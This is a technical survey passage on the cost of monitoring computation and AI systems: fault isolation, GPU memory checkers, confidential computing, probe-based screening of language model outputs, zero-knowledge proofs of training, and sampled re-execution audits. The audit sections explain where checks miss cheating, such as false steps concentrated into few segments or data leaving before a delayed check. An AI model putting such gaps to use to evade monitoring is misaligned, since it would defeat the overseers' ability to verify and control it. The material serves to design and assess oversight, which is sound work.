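*SentGuard* (2026), a system that screens a language model's answers sentence by sentence, shows how much the delay depends on whether the model waits for each check. Its average test answer has 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks, and checking a chunk takes 36 milliseconds. If the model waits after each chunk, the checks add 576 milliseconds. At 80 tokens per second, that is 29% of the time needed to write the answer. If the model writes the next chunk during the check, the delay is only 36 milliseconds, or 1.8%. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fall slightly behind. The calculated delay is then 107 milliseconds, close to the 102.5 in *SentGuard*. These delays come from simulated traces, not a live service.

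Running the monitor alongside the program avoids waiting but doesn't reduce the work of checking. The monitor still needs a processor, and if it shares the program's chip, it slows the program down even when nothing waits for it.

### Keeping a program inside its memory

Software fault isolation, which Necula and Lee compared with their certified packet filters, dates from 1993. The compiler inserts instructions that confine memory accesses, and a verifier checks that they are present, so the host doesn't have to trust the compiler. Later systems that isolated many programs from one another often slowed them by more than 20%. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia (2024) reports a slowdown of only 7% when reads, writes and jumps are all confined. He measured this on the programs his system could run from SPEC 2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks.

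The LFI verifier checks programs at load time. According to the project's documentation, it processes about 30 megabytes of machine code per second on a MacBook Air, and up to 500 with optimisations for ARM64 processors. A 10-megabyte program would therefore take between 0.02 and 0.33 seconds. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes an experimental system that uses the method to confine Linux device drivers to part of memory. These drivers normally run with the full privileges of the operating-system kernel.

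WebAssembly also confines programs, but a presentation published by the compiler project LLVM (2025) reports an overhead of 37.5% on SPEC 2017, measured on an ARM64 processor with a tool that translates WebAssembly to C. The presentation argues for Lightweight Fault Isolation, and the two figures may not cover the same programs. Part of the gap arises because WebAssembly rules out hand-written assembly code and supports few of the instructions that process several numbers at once.

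Fault isolation stops a program from leaving its region, but one of the program's arrays can still overflow into another. Preventing that takes more work at each access. *PTSan* (2026) checks each access against the object that the pointer is supposed to refer to. Programs in SPEC 2017 take 57.2% longer on average and 181% longer in the worst case. AddressSanitizer, a widely used testing tool, adds 117.4% on the same machine.

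Similar checkers exist for GPUs. cuCatch and GPUShield keep a table of where each buffer starts and ends. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer instead places guard zones around buffers, so it can miss an access that lands beyond them. *CuFuzz* (2026) reports that cuCatch and GPUShield caught all the errors in 16 tests on global memory, the GPU's main memory. But GPUShield caught none in 12 tests on shared memory, which it doesn't protect.

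*Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) reports that the software-only checkers add significant time and memory. The processor figures are only a rough guide to this overhead, because a GPU can often work on other threads while one waits for memory. These checkers find only errors that occur in the run they monitor, so they can stop a bad write in that run but can't show that the program is safe for other inputs. Programs also often divide one buffer between several data structures, and a checker that tracks only the bounds of the whole buffer can't distinguish between them.

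### Encrypted execution on GPUs

Confidential computing encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, and uses attestation to show which software the machine loaded. It can stop the machine's owner from altering a program, including any monitor built into it, but it doesn't enforce rules about what the program does.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai tested the same eight-GPU B200 machine with confidential mode on and off. Calculations on the GPU were hardly any slower, but each launch took at least 12 microseconds longer because the command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, a language model needed about 185 launches per step, and each step produced the next token for each of eight texts. At 12 microseconds each, the launches should add 2.2 milliseconds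 to the normal step time of 4.5 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.3 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third.

The 12 microseconds are a minimum. In a synthetic test with 181 separate launches per step, the added time works out to about 20 microseconds per launch. Asad and Grunseid measured 31 microseconds on a machine using all eight GPUs. Recording the 181 launches as one CUDA graph cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

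Confidential mode causes a larger loss when it makes the whole program wait while the processor copies the latest tokens from the GPU. Normally, the GPU works on the next tokens during this copy. With 64 requests at a time, throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, because the GPU was often idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread almost eliminated the loss in a test with a larger model.

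Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It reduced throughput by about 3% for a mixture-of-experts model answering requests on eight GPUs, but it made training steps 11 to 13% longer, which would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day run. When the dense model trained with 8-bit numbers, which shorten the calculations but not the communication, encryption made steps 24% longer.

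Training on many machines may lose more throughput. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data go through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect of this detour. Faster GPUs can also make the relative loss larger. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the same inference software loses about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, because the encrypted path to the GPU doesn't speed up with the chip.

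Hardware counters, which are circuits that count events such as arithmetic instructions or bytes sent, could in principle slow a program much less. They count while the program runs, so only reading them takes time. If a read takes 0.1 milliseconds and happens once a second, it adds 0.01% to the running time. These readings might be enough to enforce a limit on total computation. An instruction trace records individual instructions and their order, but at 8 bytes each, a billion instructions per second produce 8 gigabytes of records per second, which then have to be stored or examined.

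Confidential mode makes this kind of monitoring harder because it switches off GPU kernel profiling and fine-grained timers, which could leak protected data. To time individual launches, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode that slowed the machine. An operator who wants both encryption and detailed counts would need counters that only a trusted monitor can read.

### Screening what a language model reads and writes

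A classifier can read a language model's inputs and outputs and block text that breaks a rule. The simplest setup uses a second language model as the classifier. Anthropic estimates that screening its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of inference by about 25%.

Anthropic's first system for blocking dangerous requests increased computation by 23.7%, and its new one adds roughly 1%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Most of the saving comes from a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

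The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a full classifier. If the first stage uses *a* times as much compute per exchange as the full classifier and passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the total compute is *a* + *e* times that of running the full classifier on everything. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, with *a* = 1/3 and *e* = 10%, for a total of 0.43. With the probe, *a* is almost zero and *e* is 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier version's. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. The saving shrinks if a service attracts many users whose questions the probe flags, because *e* rises.

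Google's developers arrived at much the same design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Passing 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further.

Many probes can run at once if each reads very little. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes alongside a 9-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU and kept 97 to 98% of its throughput. Each probe applies a few logical operations to a few features of the model's internal state. With heavier probes that read every layer and token, throughput fell to 66 to 81% of the model's normal rate. The light probes reached only about 80% accuracy on 24 ordinary text-classification tasks, about one percentage point below much larger probes. Many of the 1,000 probes were synthetic, so the speed test does not measure accuracy.

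A more elaborate monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token that an 8-billion-parameter model generates. It adds 2.3 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a request with 1,024 output tokens from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

Throughput also depends on how much of the conversation the monitor reads at each check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the whole history after each message, the total number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the number of messages. For 100 messages of 200 tokens, a monitor that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything processes about a million. Storing intermediate results between checks can avoid much of this repeated work, but it uses memory.

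The table lists the measurements. Added time and lost throughput are separate measures, and added computation may cause no delay if it runs on other chips.

| What runs | Workload and hardware | Year | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | part of SPEC 2017, processor | 2024 | 7% more time | Yedidia |
| WebAssembly | SPEC 2017, ARM64 processor | 2025 | 37.5% more time | LLVM |
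| Memory checks for each object | SPEC 2017, x86-64 processor | 2026 | 57% more time | *PTSan* |
| AddressSanitizer | SPEC 2017, x86-64 processor | 2026 | 117% more time | *PTSan* |
| Confidential mode, standard software | 8-billion-parameter model, one B200 | 2026 | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode, modified software | 72-billion-parameter model, one B200 | 2026 | usually about 1% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
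| Confidential mode, inference | mixture of experts, eight B200s | 2026 | about 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode, training with 16-bit numbers | two models of about 40 billion parameters, eight B200s | 2026 | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1,000 light probes | 9-billion-parameter model, one A100 | 2026 | 2–3% less throughput | Spanioli and David |
| Monitor on every token | 8-billion-parameter model | 2026 | 12% more time | *ADTGuard* |
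| Probe and classifier | Claude Opus 4 traffic | 2026 | about 1% more computation | Anthropic |

### Proofs that a run happened as claimed

A load-time certificate doesn't show whether the program ran or which data it used. A cryptographic proof of a run can show that a particular computation produced a particular result, but not that the computation was safe.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its model and data that it can't later match to anything else. It then runs the computation and produces a proof that the result follows from the committed data. With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check this without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that lets auditors later request the result of any function of the committed training data and weights. For example, an auditor could have the company prove that no document on a banned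 list is in the dataset. But the proof covers only that run, and the company may have trained another model it never mentioned.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how checking can be so much faster than the original computation. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the company answers with a short formula, which halves the number of terms still in question. A sum of 2^30 terms, or about a billion, takes 30 rounds. A company that gives a false total has a tiny chance of answering every round consistently.

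The company has to do far more work because the proof must cover every intermediate value and uses whole-number arithmetic with 31 to 256 bits per number, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16. For one low-rank fine-tuning step (which trains a small addition to a fixed model) on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, but it processes one layer at a time so that the data fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

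The figures below for proofs of a single pass come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which tested the existing system zkLLM. The figures for proofs of training outcomes come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and the rest come from Xia and colleagues' review.

| What the proof shows | Time to produce | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a 7-billion-parameter model | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
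| One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds on one GPU | — | — |
| One fine-tuning step, another system | 17–31 seconds on two to four GPUs | — | under 0.2 seconds |
| A trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 megabytes | under 0.5 seconds |

The fine-tuning proofs that take 122 to 249 seconds are about 1,000 times slower than the steps they prove. If that ratio held for full training, proving every step of a run on 10,000 chips in real time would take about 10 million more chips. Checking the proofs would be no obstacle, since even 500,000 separate proofs at 0.2 seconds each would take about 28 hours to check on one machine, and some systems can combine the proofs for all steps into one.

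Proofs of inference are improving faster. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. That is about 20 times zkLLM's rate for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the claim comes from a blog post without peer review. Part of the proving time also doesn't depend on the length of the text. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time for two small models by only about 1.8. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that several machines can share the work, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

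A proof of the outcome takes little compute because it skips the training steps. It takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it can't show that the company left out forbidden data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a different compromise, in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave as well as on cryptography.

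The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert a model's numbers to whole or fixed-point numbers, so their proofs don't exactly describe a training run that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Re-running a random sample of steps

An auditor can instead repeat some of the training steps and compare the results. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the original, so checking 1% of the steps adds about 1% to the total. The auditor needs the saved state from just before each chosen step. The company must also commit to all its saved states before it learns which steps the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare honest versions of just those steps.

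If a share *p* of the steps are false and the auditor repeats *k* steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1% of the steps are false (*p* = 1%) and the auditor repeats 300 of them (*k* = 300), the chance of finding a false one is 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so repeating 300 steps is enough whether the run has 50,000 steps or 5 million. The table shows how many steps the auditor must repeat in a run of 500,000 for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

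| False steps | Steps to repeat | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 29 | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | about 300 | 0.06% |
| 500 | about 3,000 | 0.6% |
| 10 | about 129,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 95% |

Sampling is likely to catch a company that secretly trains on forbidden data for much of a run, but very likely to miss a single forbidden act. A memory-safety rule needs a check on every write, because one bad write may be enough for an attack.

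Saving the complete state of a large model after every step would take a great deal of storage. If the company saves it every 1,000 steps instead, the run has 500 segments and the auditor has to repeat whole segments. The company could then put all 5,000 false steps into five segments. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor must repeat 225 segments, or 45% of the run. If the auditor could check single steps, repeating 0.06% of the run would be enough.

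A repeated training step may also give a slightly different result even when no one cheats, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. Either the auditor has to allow small differences, which a cheater might exploit, or the company has to train with software that gives identical results each time. Whoever repeats a step has to see the data and the weights, unless the step runs inside a protected machine.

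An auditor could combine the methods by asking for cryptographic proofs of only the sampled steps, which would keep the data private. At 1,000 times the computation of running a step, 300 proofs would take as much computation as running 300,000 steps. That is far less than proving every step would take, but still 60% of the original run.

Sampling also works for screening conversations, but each check may miss something. If a service checks one exchange in ten and its classifier catches 90% of the bad ones it checks, it catches only 9% of all bad exchanges. A user who makes 20 bad requests has an 85% chance of being caught at least once, but the service will probably have answered several of them before it first catches one.

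### What other savings give up

Moving a check out of a loop, as the launch precondition does for the array loop, can save time without missing any violations. *PTSan* similarly moves part of its work on pointers out of loops, which removes most of that part's overhead. But the positions the loop will use have to be known before it starts. Suppose a loop stops as soon as it finds a zero. A check before the loop has to allow for it reaching the end, so it may reject a run that would have stopped safely after three numbers.

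Dedicated circuits also help, but only modestly. A processor feature that ignores the extra bits *PTSan* stores in pointers reduces the added time from 57.2% to 46.4%. Memory tagging on ARM processors goes further by comparing a small tag on each pointer with a tag on the memory it refers to. But *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) finds that using it to confine programs still has high and variable overhead. The tags have only four bits, so if the system assigns them at random, a wrong pointer matches one time in 16. Circuits are also hard to change after manufacture, so a new rule may need new chips.

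Delaying the check removes most of the waiting, but the monitor then detects some violations after they have happened. In training, that may be acceptable, because the operator can return to the last saved state and lose only the work since then. But returning to a saved state does not retrieve data that have left the machine. If a connection carries 10 gigabytes per second and the check finishes a tenth of a second late, a gigabyte has already left. The operator can prevent this by holding outgoing data in a buffer until the check finishes, as *SentGuard* does with text. In this example, the buffer would need to hold at least a gigabyte, and all outgoing data would arrive a tenth of a second later.
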